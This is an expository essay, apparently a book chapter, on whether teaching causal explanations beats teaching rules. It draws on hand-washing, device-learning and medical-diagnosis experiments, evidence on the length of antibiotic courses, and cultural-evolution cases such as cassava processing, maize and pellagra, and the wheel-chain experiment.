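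Deutsch would not accept this, because he thinks a theory can make a risky prediction and still be worthless. His example, from *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Anyone could test it, but he thinks we are right not to bother, because nobody has explained why grass should work. His critics can reply that the theory is improbable because we have plenty of experience of grass and colds. They also have a point that there is no measure of how "hard to vary" an explanation is. An explanation may seem impossible to change only because nobody has thought of an alternative yet.

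An explanation can also apply to many cases and still be false. The mistaken acid theory of scurvy applied to limes as readily as to lemons. Even a true explanation can seem to apply more widely than it does, as "wild yeast is everywhere" did in the argument about cider.

Deutsch addresses a problem that the formal methods mostly leave to the user, which is how to arrive at the causal model in the first place. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that somebody can already draw the graph and mark where two populations differ. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations took intuition and factual knowledge, and called it an art. Edwin Chadwick could have applied the transport formula correctly to the London cholera figures, with the smell of each district as z, but he could not have learned from the formula that he needed to add a column for the water company.

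## Experiments on teaching people reasons instead of rules

According to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that adapts well to a wide range of changes must have learned a causal model, but this doesn't mean that people who learn a causal model will adapt well. A child can know how a virus spreads and still not wash her hands, so only experiments can show whether teaching people reasons works better than teaching them rules.

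### Hand-washing in Hong Kong

When SARS reached Hong Kong in 2003, public notices showed people how to wash their hands. Soon afterwards Terry Au, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, sent researchers into schools to see how children understood such advice. *Do You Understand?* (HKU Bulletin, 2006) reports that adults told the children to wash their hands "frequently", which to a young child could mean three times a day or once a minute. The children wore masks all day but took them off for PE. Whatever was on the masks got onto their hands, and then onto the ball they threw to each other.

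Children usually know that germs cause illness, but many think of germs as something like dirt. Au and Romo (1999), in *Mechanical Causality in Children's "Folkbiology"*, asked 105 American schoolchildren why a fish left on a table overnight would have more germs by morning. About a quarter talked about germs moving onto the fish, and none mentioned germs multiplying. The wording may have encouraged this, because the question was about germs getting on the fish. In a second study with a more neutral question, 72 percent of one school's 25 fifth-graders talked about germs breeding or dying. They had recently seen a film about it.

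Au and colleagues therefore designed a short course called Think Biology, and published the results in 2008. *Theory-based explanation as intervention* (Weisman and Markman, 2017) describes the experiment. Third- and fourth-graders learned that cold and flu viruses thrive in the body, survive for hours on cool surfaces, and die when boiled, cooked or disinfected. They also learned that only live viruses cause infection, and that these enter through the eyes, nose and mouth. Other children took a course their teachers had put together from Department of Health material, which covered symptoms, complications, treatment and a list of things to do and avoid.

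Before the courses, the researchers asked the children to help put crackers into bags for other children, and 14 percent washed their hands first. After the courses, they asked the children to help fold paper napkins for a party. Of the children who had learned the list, 14 percent washed their hands, compared with 41 percent of the Think Biology group.

The napkins made this a test of extrapolation, because a rule about washing your hands before touching food does not cover them. But a child who knows that a virus can survive for hours on a surface and enter through the mouth can work out that a napkin might carry one.

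The result is encouraging, but most of the Think Biology children still didn't wash their hands. The study also seems to have been small. HKU Bulletin mentions up to 40 children in two schools, and if about 20 took each course, the difference comes to five or six children. In a version that Au presented in *Folkbiology Meets Microbiology* (2005), one fourth-grade class took each course. The researchers assigned the courses at random, but with only two classes, a livelier teacher could have produced the same difference.

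The comparison was also not purely between reasons and rules, because the teachers' course taught part of the mechanism. It explained that people fall ill when germs in droplets from coughs and sneezes enter the body, but not how long the germs survive or what kills them, which a child needs to know to judge a napkin or a mask.

Au had developed the method in Los Angeles for a course about HIV. Schools usually taught precautions against HIV as rules to memorise, while this course derived them from what a virus needs to survive. According to Weisman and Markman, it helped American middle-school pupils judge the risk of infection in unfamiliar situations. Au chose colds and flu for Hong Kong partly because researchers can watch children wash their hands.

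### Does understanding change behaviour?

Weisman and Markman review four cases in which, they argue, a short explanation worked better than official health advice. Only two measured what people did. One was the Hong Kong experiment, and in the other, preschool children heard stories explaining that foods contain different invisible nutrients and that the body needs all of them. The amount of vegetables these children took at snack time then rose more than it did among children who had heard books recommended by the US Department of Agriculture.

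The other two cases measured attitudes and intentions. In one, parents and other adults became more favourable to vaccination after reading how dangerous measles can be, but not after reading that vaccines do not cause autism. The successful text explained why the disease matters, not how a vaccine works, so the result is weak evidence about whether explaining a mechanism helps.

*How Children Develop Healthy Behavioral Choices to Promote Illness Prevention* (LoBue, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2023) notes that many studies examine what children understand about illness, but very few examine whether that understanding affects what they do. A typical result about understanding comes from *A Theory-Based Approach to Teaching Young Children About Health*, which randomly assigned 60 children to a lesson that connected facts about health causally, a lesson without these connections, or no lesson.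 The children taught the causal connections ended up with the most accurate idea of health.

For *Using Storybooks to Teach Children About Illness Transmission* (2020), Conrad, Kim and colleagues read 67 library storybooks about being ill and found that only 10 mentioned germs or another biological cause. They then took a story about a girl called Prudence and changed one page. In one version, her friend George had germs, which got onto his toys and then reached her. A second version mentioned only the germs, and a third only the shared toys. Of 119 children aged three to five, 71 heard one of these versions, and the rest heard the story without a cause or no story at all.

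Among the 71 children, the number who could explain how someone catches a cold rose from 5 to 14, or from 7 to 20 percent. In the comparison groups it rose from 2 to 6 out of 48. That increase could easily be chance, but it is not clearly smaller than the first. The children then chose between two identical toys, one of which a child with a cold had supposedly played with. The 20 children who could explain colds tended to avoid that toy, but they may have been more advanced to begin with, and there were too few of them to show whether the story had changed anyone's choice. Only 28 percent of the children could remember how Prudence got ill.

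*Evaluation of the impact of a targeted hygiene intervention* (Bloomfield and Ackerley, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 2,539 adults in England to watch one of two videos. One was a seven-minute story about a family who stop germs from spreading by cleaning at key moments, such as after handling raw meat. The other was about an unrelated health topic. Everyone then answered the same questions, and the table shows the average scores.

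| Questions | Unrelated video | Hygiene video |
|---|---|---|
| How germs spread and when hygiene matters | 70% | 76% |
| What to do when handling raw food | 92% | 91% |
| What to do when someone at home is ill | 79% | 79% |

The video slightly improved people's understanding but did not improve their choices. Of the people who had watched it, 47 percent said they would probably clean the kitchen floor after chopping raw meat, compared with 48 percent of the others. Bloomfield and Ackerley think people fall back on habits they learned from their families, schools and public campaigns.

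The questions about choices were not a very good test, however. People could tick "very likely" for both the chopping board and the floor even if they knew which mattered more. The raw-food scores were also so high that they could hardly improve. Some of the marking is debatable too. The researchers counted opening a window as inappropriate when someone has a stomach bug, but vomiting can spray norovirus into the air. A better test would be to give people ten minutes to clean a kitchen and watch where they start.

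### Learning to fire a phaser

Experimenters cannot easily control what people already know about germs. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, avoided this problem by inventing a control panel with a few switches, buttons and lights. They asked 40 people to learn ten procedures for it. Two made a light flash when everything was working, and the other eight dealt with faults, some of which had no workaround.

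Half the participants learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram of what was supposedly inside the device, a phaser, which is the ray gun on the *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*. Energy flowed through a booster into two stores, and a selector switch connected one of the stores to the phaser. Both groups then had the same training, in which they had to get each procedure right three times in a row.

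| | Learned by rote | Learned the diagram first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct over all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct a week later | 71% | 78% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Used a shortcut a week later, when there was one | 16% | 48% |

The groups differed most in their use of shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had designed four of the procedures to include unnecessary steps. For example, if the booster's light stays off when the power comes on, no energy can reach the phaser, but the official procedure still required people to set the selector and press the firing button before reporting the fault. Only someone who knows the diagram can tell that these steps are safe to skip.

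The diagram took about 19 minutes to learn and saved about 13 minutes of training. A company that only needed staff to get through the ten procedures once would have done better to skip it. Learning the diagram is worth the extra time when people have to remember the procedures for a while, or when something happens that the procedures do not cover.

Knowing the diagram also caused some mistakes. People who had learned it decided about 49 times, without pressing the firing button to check, that the device could not work, compared with about 15 times in the rote group. When the main store's light was on but the phaser did not fire, the phaser itself had to be broken, so there was no point in trying the other store, but most people tried it anyway. A week later, only 11 percent of the diagram group handled this fault correctly, against 21 percent of the rote group. The diagram group had all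 the information they needed to work it out, but most of them did not use it.

In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten people to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram took 7.4 actions on average to make the light flash for the first time, using a method that required seven. Four of the five who had not studied it found a method that required only five actions, but they took 26 actions on average to find it. They pressed buttons with the power off, or held them down while they turned other switches.

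### Which facts about a mechanism help

Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then tested which part of the explanation had helped. Thirty new people tried to work out how to operate the panel after one of four kinds of preparation. Two groups learned how the controls connected to the parts, one with the *Star Trek* story and the other with meaningless names such as "pulser". A third read an equally long account of the invented physics of phasers, with a diagram of the main components but nothing about the controls. The fourth learned nothing about the inside of the device. The table gives the average number of actions they tried in each situation.

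| | Without *Star Trek* | With *Star Trek* |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn how the controls connect | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Learned how the controls connect | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The story made no difference to people who knew the connections. The physics may have helped the others slightly, but those groups had five people each, so the difference could be due to chance.

Kieras and Bovair had already proposed that knowing how a device works helps only if people can infer from it what to do. By this standard, the depth of an explanation matters less than whether people can use it to work the controls. Almost everyone can make an international phone call without knowing how the telephone network works, and knowing would not help them dial. Learning the structure of a yeast cell would likewise not help a baker make bread.

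This may also explain some of the differences between the health studies. The children in Hong Kong learned facts from which they could work out something new, that hands matter even when there is no food around. Most of the English adults already knew to clean the chopping board. They needed a reason to leave the floor alone, and a video about how germs travel gives them one only if they also stop believing that germs breed on dirt and spread by themselves. Sixty percent of those who watched the video still believed this, compared with 77 percent of those who did not watch it.

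### Medical students a week later

Medical students spend years on anatomy and physiology before they see many patients. To test whether this kind of knowledge makes them better at diagnosis, Woods, Neville and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis*, taught 58 first- and second-year students about four diseases, either of the nerves or of the joints and connective tissue. Everyone learned the same symptoms. One group also learned what caused the symptoms, while the other learned how common the diseases were, how they usually turned out and similar facts.

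For example, stroke patients often have exaggerated reflexes, and the big toe turns upwards when a doctor strokes the sole of the foot (the Babinski sign). A student can memorise these signs separately, or she can learn that the stroke has interrupted the nerve pathways through which the brain normally restrains such reflexes, which explains both signs.

The students diagnosed twelve written cases right after studying and twelve new ones a week later, without studying again. Both groups got about 70 percent right the first time. A week later, the students who had learned causes got 62 percent right and the others got 51 percent.

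When the researchers tested memory after a week, the groups remembered the symptoms equally well, at 77 and 76 percent, so better recall does not seem to explain why learning the causes helped. Woods and colleagues suggest that the causes helped students see which symptoms belonged together, so that they gave more weight to those that fitted the disease, but they say they do not know exactly how this works.

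An earlier experiment by the same group had a similar result. Psychology students who learned the probability of each symptom lost 10 percent in a week, and those who learned causes lost nothing. Both experiments used beginners who knew only what they had read in one session. Doctors, by contrast, have seen hundreds of patients and rely heavily on their memory of similar cases.

When researchers asked doctors to think aloud, the doctors mentioned little basic science while making routine diagnoses. Experts mentioned it much more when Geoffrey Norman and colleagues gave them very difficult cases. In 2007 Woods, Brooks and Norman reported that causal knowledge helped beginners with difficult cases too. A doctor who has seen a rash many times does not need to think about its cause, but she may have to if the patient's symptoms do not fit any disease she remembers.

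### Results that point the other way

In *Speed Kills?* (2006), Woods and other colleagues studied how students used what they had learned. Those who had learned causes did worse when told to be thorough, with 67 percent correct against 73 percent. If they had been reasoning through the mechanism step by step, being told to take care should have helped. It seems more likely that the causes had shaped their overall impression of each disease, and that deliberate analysis got in the way.

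In *Learning to Operate Complex Devices* (1991), Peter Dixon and Gerri Gabrys taught people to use one device and then another. People learned the second device more easily if its procedures resembled those of the first, but similarity only in the underlying concepts did not help. This counts against the view that understanding is what carries over. A causal model can carry over because most of its parts stay true when one of them changes, but a learner who already knows a sequence of steps may try that first and never use the model. Groups can also improve a device without any of their members understanding it.

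Dixon and Gabrys's result is compatible with Kieras's. Kieras's subjects who learned how the controls connected to the phaser had no procedure to adapt, and could read the right steps off the diagram. When a familiar procedure is available and nearly fits, adapting it is quicker than starting from an idea of how the machine works. But people may wrongly think a procedure fits, as lime juice seemed to fit the navy's rule about lemons.

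### Teaching a doubtful reason

*Considering children's folkbiology in health education* (2010) lists finishing every course of antibiotics among typical health dos and don'ts, along with washing hands and cooking chicken thoroughly. In an unpublished 2014 study that Weisman and Markman describe, Hasan and Markman tried to get adults to follow the antibiotics rule by explaining it.

In one experiment, 125 people were asked to imagine that a doctor had prescribed them an antibiotic. Everyone received a label telling them to finish it and a leaflet about the drug. One group also looked at a CDC website about antibiotic resistance. Another read a short explanation that the weakest bacteria die first, so a patient who stops early leaves the tougher ones alive to multiply and may breed resistant bacteria.

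Of those who read the explanation, 76 percent said they would be unlikely to lower the dose if they felt better after a few days, compared with 63 percent of those who had only the label and leaflet and 48 percent of those who had also seen the website. If they dropped the last few days' pills down the sink, 66 percent of the explanation group said they would ask for more, compared with 49 and 48 percent of the other two groups. The explanation does seem to have persuaded people, but the pills were imaginary, and real patients have to remember each dose and put up with the side effects.

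The claim that finishing a course of antibiotics prevents resistance may be wrong for most common infections. In *The Antibiotic Course Has Had Its Day* (2017), Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued that there is little evidence that stopping early breeds resistance, and good reason to think that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary does. Many of the resistant bacteria that worry doctors normally live harmlessly in the gut, in the nose or on the skin. Each extra day of treatment kills more of their sensitive competitors and leaves the resistant ones more room, even if the infection has already gone.

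The older argument has some basis in tuberculosis, where inadequate treatment can leave resistant bacteria behind and patients need several drugs for months. But it became general advice without much testing. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 about an imaginary man who takes too little of it for a sore throat, makes his streptococci resistant and passes them to his wife. The streptococcus that usually causes bacterial sore throats has still not become resistant to penicillin.

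Trials since then have mostly supported shorter courses, though not for every infection:

- In a US trial published in 2022, 380 young children who were recovering from pneumonia after about five days of antibiotics received either five more days of the drug or a placebo. They recovered about equally well, and those on the placebo had fewer resistance genes in the bacteria in their throats.
- The BALANCE trial (2024) compared seven and fourteen days of treatment in 3,608 hospital patients with bacteria in their blood. Within 90 days, 14.5 percent of the seven-day group and 16.1 percent of the fourteen-day group had died, so the shorter course was at least about as safe.
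- In a 2016 trial of ear infections in children under two, treatment failed in 34 percent of those who had five days of antibiotics and 16 percent of those who had ten. The shorter course did not reduce resistance either.

Doctors set the length of treatment in all these trials, so none of them shows that patients should stop whenever they feel better. It is still sensible to take antibiotics as prescribed or ask the doctor about stopping. But the trials do undermine the reason that Hasan and Markman taught. People who believe it might ask for extra pills "to be safe", or distrust a doctor who prescribes five days instead of ten. Someone who knew only the rule "finish what the doctor prescribed" would take the five days and stop.

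Weisman and Markman think explanations have an advantage because people hold on to them when they meet advice that seems to conflict. They expect details to change as research advances, but think the underlying logic of a mechanism is less likely to change. With antibiotics, however, the logic itself came into question in the same year as their review. A persuasive explanation helps people keep a good habit, but it also makes them harder to correct when the explanation is wrong.

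### Overestimating what one understands

People are also poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of these worked, the participants rated their understanding lower than before. Many had apparently confused recognising the parts, or being able to use the device, with knowing how it worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

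The researchers found that people overestimated their knowledge much less when asked about procedures, such as how to bake chocolate-chip cookies. After trying to write down a procedure, most people found that they knew it about as well as they had thought. This makes sense because most people have tried to bake something and found out which steps they cannot remember. But they can use a toilet for a lifetime without ever having to test their idea of what happens in the cistern.

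Keil has since argued that the illusion can be useful, because people would never get anything done if every missing detail stopped them. Weisman and Markman agree, and recommend giving people only as much of the mechanism as they need to see why an action works. For instance, the preschool children in the nutrition study learned that the stomach has "a special way" of breaking up food, which explains very little but was enough for choosing vegetables.

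How much explanation people need depends on what they will have to do. A child who knows that viruses survive on surfaces can decide to wash her hands before folding napkins. If she has to decide whether soap, cold water or a wipe will do, she also needs to know what destroys a virus and what only removes it. She may not notice that she doesn't know this until someone asks her to explain it.

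## Traditions that work without being understood

People can flush a toilet without knowing how the cistern works, because somebody else worked out the design. The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people use most of their skills without understanding why they work, even in societies without engineers. If he is right, people owe much less of their success to explanations than they think, and those who insist on a reason for everything may harm themselves.

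*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) begins with an American party of 27 men who tried to cross Panama in 1854. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they could not make one that worked. They signaled to each other with gunshots, but high-pitched sounds carry poorly through forest, which is why the Cuna used drums. They ate poisonous plants and a deadly toad. Six had died by the time a British team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the others.

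The men were presumably as clever as the Cuna, but they had neither the Cuna's rules nor the facts about local plants to reason from. The story therefore shows how little intelligent people can work out in a few weeks without either, but not which of the two would have helped more.

### How a practice can improve through copying

Henrich attributes skills like those of the Cuna to cumulative cultural evolution. Each generation learns a body of skills from the previous one, changes it slightly and passes on a version that is, on average, a little better. It works roughly as follows:

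1. People do the same job in different ways, because of mistakes, luck or deliberate experiments.
2. Some of them get better results, such as more meat or healthier children.
3. Learners copy people who seem successful, or whom others respect.
4. Methods that helped those people succeed become more common, and the next generation starts from there.

People can benefit from copying someone successful without knowing which habits led to the success. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), a blogger's discussion of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, quotes Henrich's example of a basketball star who practises hard, prays before games and likes carrots. A young player who cannot tell which of these matters may copy all three. The prayer and the carrots take little effort, and the player still benefits from the practice.

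This kind of selection can be very slow. Suppose one household in 100 has a better method of preparing some food, and learners are 10 percent more likely to copy a household that uses it than one that doesn't. The ratio of households with the method to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. It reaches 1 to 1 when 1.1ⁿ = 99, after about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years. With an advantage of 50 percent it takes about 11 generations. (Both percentages are invented.) People who notice that a method works and recommend it to their neighbours can spread it much faster.

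A useful practice can even come with a false explanation. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid shark meat, which contains chemicals that can cause birth defects. When anthropologists pressed them for a reason, the women said the baby might be born with shark skin. A woman who realized this was false and ate shark meat would have been worse off than one who believed it.

### Cassava and the missing symptom

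Henrich's best-known example is cassava, also called manioc, a South American root that grows in poor soil and, because it is poisonous, resists pests. Its cells store a compound called linamarin separately from an enzyme that breaks it down. Crushing the cells mixes the two and releases cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live largely on bitter varieties, which contain a lot of linamarin, and their method of preparing them takes several days.

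| Step | What happens to the poison | What the cook can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scrape and grate the roots | The enzyme reaches the linamarin and releases cyanide | The root turns into wet pulp |
| Wash the pulp | Water carries off much of the poison | Fibre, starch and liquid separate |
| Boil the liquid | Cyanide escapes as gas | The liquid becomes a drink |
| Leave the fibre and starch for two days | More of the poison breaks down and escapes | The mixture ferments and turns sour |
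| Bake the mixture | Heat drives off more cyanide | It becomes a flat bread |

A cook could simply boil the roots, as people do with sweet varieties. Boiling removes much of the bitterness and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea. But heat also destroys the enzyme, so some linamarin stays in the food. Over the years, it can cause goitre (a swelling in the neck) and nerve damage.

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who wonders why she spends a quarter of her day on this work. She decides its purpose is to remove the bitterness, and tests this by leaving out steps. The food tastes fine, nobody is ill the next morning, and she has more time for her children. Years later the family develops symptoms that she has no reason to connect with the change. She has probably never seen them before, because everyone around her uses the full method.

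Her reasoning is sound, but she tests only for taste and sudden illness, and the harm develops slowly. The navy had the same problem with lime juice, which seemed to work as long as voyages were short. Henrich concludes that people evolved to trust inherited practices over their own judgment. Slate Star Codex makes the stronger claim that for most of history "using reason would get you killed".

### What critics say about the cassava story

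The mother is imaginary, and a real one might have had a good reason to keep the last step. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the early steps take the most work and remove most of the poison. The benefits of these steps are obvious, because unprocessed bitter cassava tastes horrible and makes people violently ill. The final step before baking is waiting. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relies on, whether waiting affected the taste. She replied that it makes the bread more like sourdough and improves its texture, and that people often remarked on how well a woman's bread had turned out.

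A Tukanoan woman who skipped the wait would therefore get worse bread within days. She would not need blind faith in her ancestors to keep waiting, although she would not know that the wait protected her family's nerves. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may like sour bread only because they grew up with it. They suggest testing this by asking people from other cultures to taste both kinds.

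Benquo (*Reason isn't magic*, 2019) thinks the cassava story is unfair to reason. It compares hundreds of years of trial and error with perhaps a day's thought by people who were just trying to get by. The people who tell it also chose it because the harm is so hard to notice. And Africans who adopted cassava without the long processing gained a crop that grew where others failed, along with many hours of free time. These benefits might have been worth some cyanide. People today make a similar choice when they eat convenience food that they know is bad for them.

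The first two points are fair. The third applies better to the crop than to the missing steps, because a family can only weigh saved hours against illness if it knows what causes the illness. A reader of the essay suggested a better argument, that Europeans who saw experienced growers take so much trouble could have guessed it had a purpose, even if the growers' explanation made no sense to them. That would have given them a reason, based on evidence, to follow a rule they did not understand.

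Another reader, DirectedEvolution, doubts that the process was blind. Cassava can poison people within hours, so the first growers had many chances to notice the danger, try remedies and tell their children what worked. This seems likely for the early steps, but it does not explain how anybody could have discovered the slow damage. According to Mercier and Morin, though, nobody needed to discover it.

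### The wheel experiment

Psychologists can watch a method improve in a laboratory, though they can't rerun the history of cassava. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the students could move closer to the hub or further out.

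Two things determine the wheel's speed. A wheel is easier to set spinning if its weights are near the hub, and it can get a better start if one side is heavier and begins high enough to pull the wheel forward as it falls. The best design is a compromise between the two.

The researchers ran 14 chains of five students. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two designs and their speeds before starting. After their attempts, all the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster.

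The average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time on the track from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have gone at about 154 metres an hour. But the students' understanding of why the wheels worked did not improve. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

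In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to the speed. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about how close the weights were to the hub, 17 got one about the heavy side, and only 6 got one that covered both. The other 18 got irrelevant theories.

The half-right theories narrowed what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about that principle and worse on questions about the heavy side. Students given the other theory showed the reverse pattern. Both groups may have done worse on one principle simply because they saw fewer kinds of wheel, since students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels also did worse on questions about the heavy side.

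The experiment is good evidence that a group can improve a device faster than its members come to understand it. It is weaker evidence about cassava, because the students saw the exact speed of every wheel as soon as it reached the bottom, while a Tukanoan cook has no such reading for cyanide. The students also seem to have had some useful intuitions, though not enough to do well on the test. Olivier Morin, a critic of the cassava story, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they had avoided changes that would make both the start and the spin worse.

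### Did the students understand more than the test showed?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, was working on the opposite theory when the results came out. He and Emanuelle Reynaud thought people improve technology largely through technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a possible flaw the Lyon group noticed in the test. Students could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, but this was always wrong. Students who expected each of the three possible answers to be correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and lost about three points out of ten, whatever they knew.

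The Lyon group built its own wheel, removed that option and wrote longer tests. This time the students' understanding rose along with the speed. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd object that the Lyon theory neglects the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others, though they do not dispute that people reason about tools.

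A third group, in Gothenburg, repeated the experiment with 90 people. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report that test scores rose slightly along the chains but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The quality of the written theories also improved from the first person in the chain to the fourth, but people with better theories did tend to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues think the test measured the wrong skill, since the participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

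This is a reasonable criticism of the original test, but the written theories have a problem too. Everyone after the first person had read a predecessor's theory before writing their own, so they could copy a good sentence just as they could copy a good wheel. People with fast wheels also had better material to write about, so the fast wheels may have improved the theories rather than the theories improving the wheels.

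More recent work suggests that people often think about how something works while they copy it. In a 2025 brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, brain areas involved in technical reasoning were active while people watched others make tools. But this activity does not show that the watchers' ideas were correct, since the students with half-right theories about the wheel were reasoning too.

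### Bow makers in Tanzania

The Hadza of northern Tanzania provide a test outside the laboratory. Over 95 percent of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making toy versions at about three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, who worked with Robert Boyd, interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. They asked what would happen if a maker changed one feature of a bow, such as whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to pull or the string sat further from the wood.

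Judged against engineering studies of bows, the men's answers showed that they understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom more than any attempt to improve performance.

The lack of a difference with age is surprising, because a hunter sees at once how his arrow flies and has decades to experiment. Perhaps he rarely changes only one feature at a time. He may also have practical knowledge that he can't put into words in an interview, as the Gothenburg group suspected of its wheel builders. Harris does not think the study proves that understanding is irrelevant. He expects people to need it for some parts of a bow and to be able to rely on custom for others.

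### Maize without the lime

A tradition is weakest when people take only part of it somewhere else. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long prepared maize by heating and soaking it in water with wood ash or with lime made by burning limestone or shells. Most of the niacin (a B vitamin) in maize is in a form that the human gut cannot absorb, and the alkaline ash or lime releases it. People who eat little but untreated maize can develop pellagra, which causes a rash, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death. Henrich reports that when researchers asked cooks about the ash, the cooks called it their "custom" and said that it was not necessary.

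Treating maize with lime also has benefits that a cook can see. It loosens the tough skin of the grain and makes a dough that holds together, which tortillas require. Europeans who planted maize after Columbus already had mills that could grind it dry, and they ate it as porridge or polenta, so they didn't need the visible benefits of lime. They also didn't know about its nutritional benefit.

The Spanish doctor Gaspar Casal described pellagra among poor peasants in Asturias in 1735. It later became common in northern Italy, where many doctors blamed a poison in mouldy maize. In the early 20th century it spread through the American South, where poor families lived on cornmeal, fatty pork and molasses. Slate Star Codex puts the American toll at three million cases and up to 100,000 deaths. The missing lime was only part of the reason, because the body can also make niacin from a component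 of protein that is plentiful in milk, eggs and lean meat. People who could afford these foods stayed healthy while eating the same cornmeal.

By then germ theory was at the height of its success, and a commission that surveyed mill villages in South Carolina concluded that pellagra was probably infectious. In 1914 the US Public Health Service gave the problem to Joseph Goldberger, who had spent his career on infectious diseases. He noticed that in asylums and orphanages the inmates got pellagra but the nurses and attendants never seemed to. The staff spent every day with the patients and would almost certainly have caught an infection, but they ate better than the inmates did.

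Goldberger tested this in several ways:

- At two orphanages in Mississippi, where there had been more than 200 cases in 1914, he added milk, eggs, meat and beans to the diet. Of 172 children with earlier attacks whom he followed for a year, one relapsed.
- In 1915 he put eleven convicts on a diet of maize, white flour, rice, syrup and a few vegetables, in return for pardons. Within about six months at least six had the rash. The other prisoners on the same farm had none.
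- In 1916 he, his wife and several colleagues injected themselves with patients' blood or swallowed capsules of their skin scales, urine and faeces. None of them developed pellagra.

The first two tests showed that diet could prevent pellagra and cause it, but they did not identify the missing substance. Goldberger then showed that cheap brewer's yeast worked against pellagra, and the Red Cross distributed it after the Mississippi flood of 1927. In 1937, eight years after Goldberger's death, the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem found that niacin cured the equivalent disease in dogs, and doctors soon used it to cure people.

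Americans could have ended the epidemic by preparing corn the way Mexicans did, if they had known that it mattered. Once they knew about the missing vitamin, they had other choices. Millers began adding niacin to flour and cornmeal around 1940, so a family in Georgia could keep eating its usual cornbread.

### Cassava without the waiting

Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa in the 16th and 17th centuries, but they didn't bring Amazonian cooks to show people how to prepare it. Henrich treats this as a natural experiment in the passage that Slate Star Codex quotes. Some African communities developed good methods, but these have spread slowly. Chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem there hundreds of years later.

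The worst result is konzo, a disease in which a person's legs suddenly and permanently become stiff and weak. It mostly affects children and young women in poor rural areas. They have usually eaten badly processed bitter cassava for weeks and little protein, which helps the body neutralise cyanide.

But some people have developed konzo even though they knew a good method of processing cassava. A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing. That year the harvest failed, and the government paid very high prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. In what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers later linked konzo to shorter soaking. Villagers had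 cut the soaking time from three days to one so that they could sell more cassava in Kinshasa.

These families knew the complete rule, but not how dangerous it was to break it or what to do if they could not wait. The Australian chemist Howard Bradbury worked out a solution from the chemistry. Cassava flour still contains some of the enzyme, which needs water to act. If a cook wets the flour, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it in the sun for two hours, the enzyme breaks down most of the remaining linamarin and the cyanide escapes into the air. The first Congolese village to use this method had no new cases of konzo while researchers were monitoring it. One village is weak evidence, but later programmes in other villages had similar results.

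### Stable and changing conditions

These cases suggest that people can trust a practice nobody understands if it meets three conditions. The plant, the diet and the way of life are much the same as when the practice developed. A great many people have tried variations, and the results influenced which ones others copied. Age alone is not enough, as the rules of Leviticus show. Finally, those who take up the practice copy all of it, including the parts that seem pointless. The Tukanoans' cassava bread meets these conditions fairly well, but polenta in 18th-century Italy did not.

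Even in stable conditions, small improvements eventually run out. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes refining a device from adding a new physical principle to it. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so makers gained speed by enlarging that wheel, until the bicycles became dangerous to ride. The chain drive then let a small wheel turn quickly. The wheel experiment tested only refinement, because the students could only move four weights, each of which had a best position. It therefore provides little evidence about how people came up with the chain.

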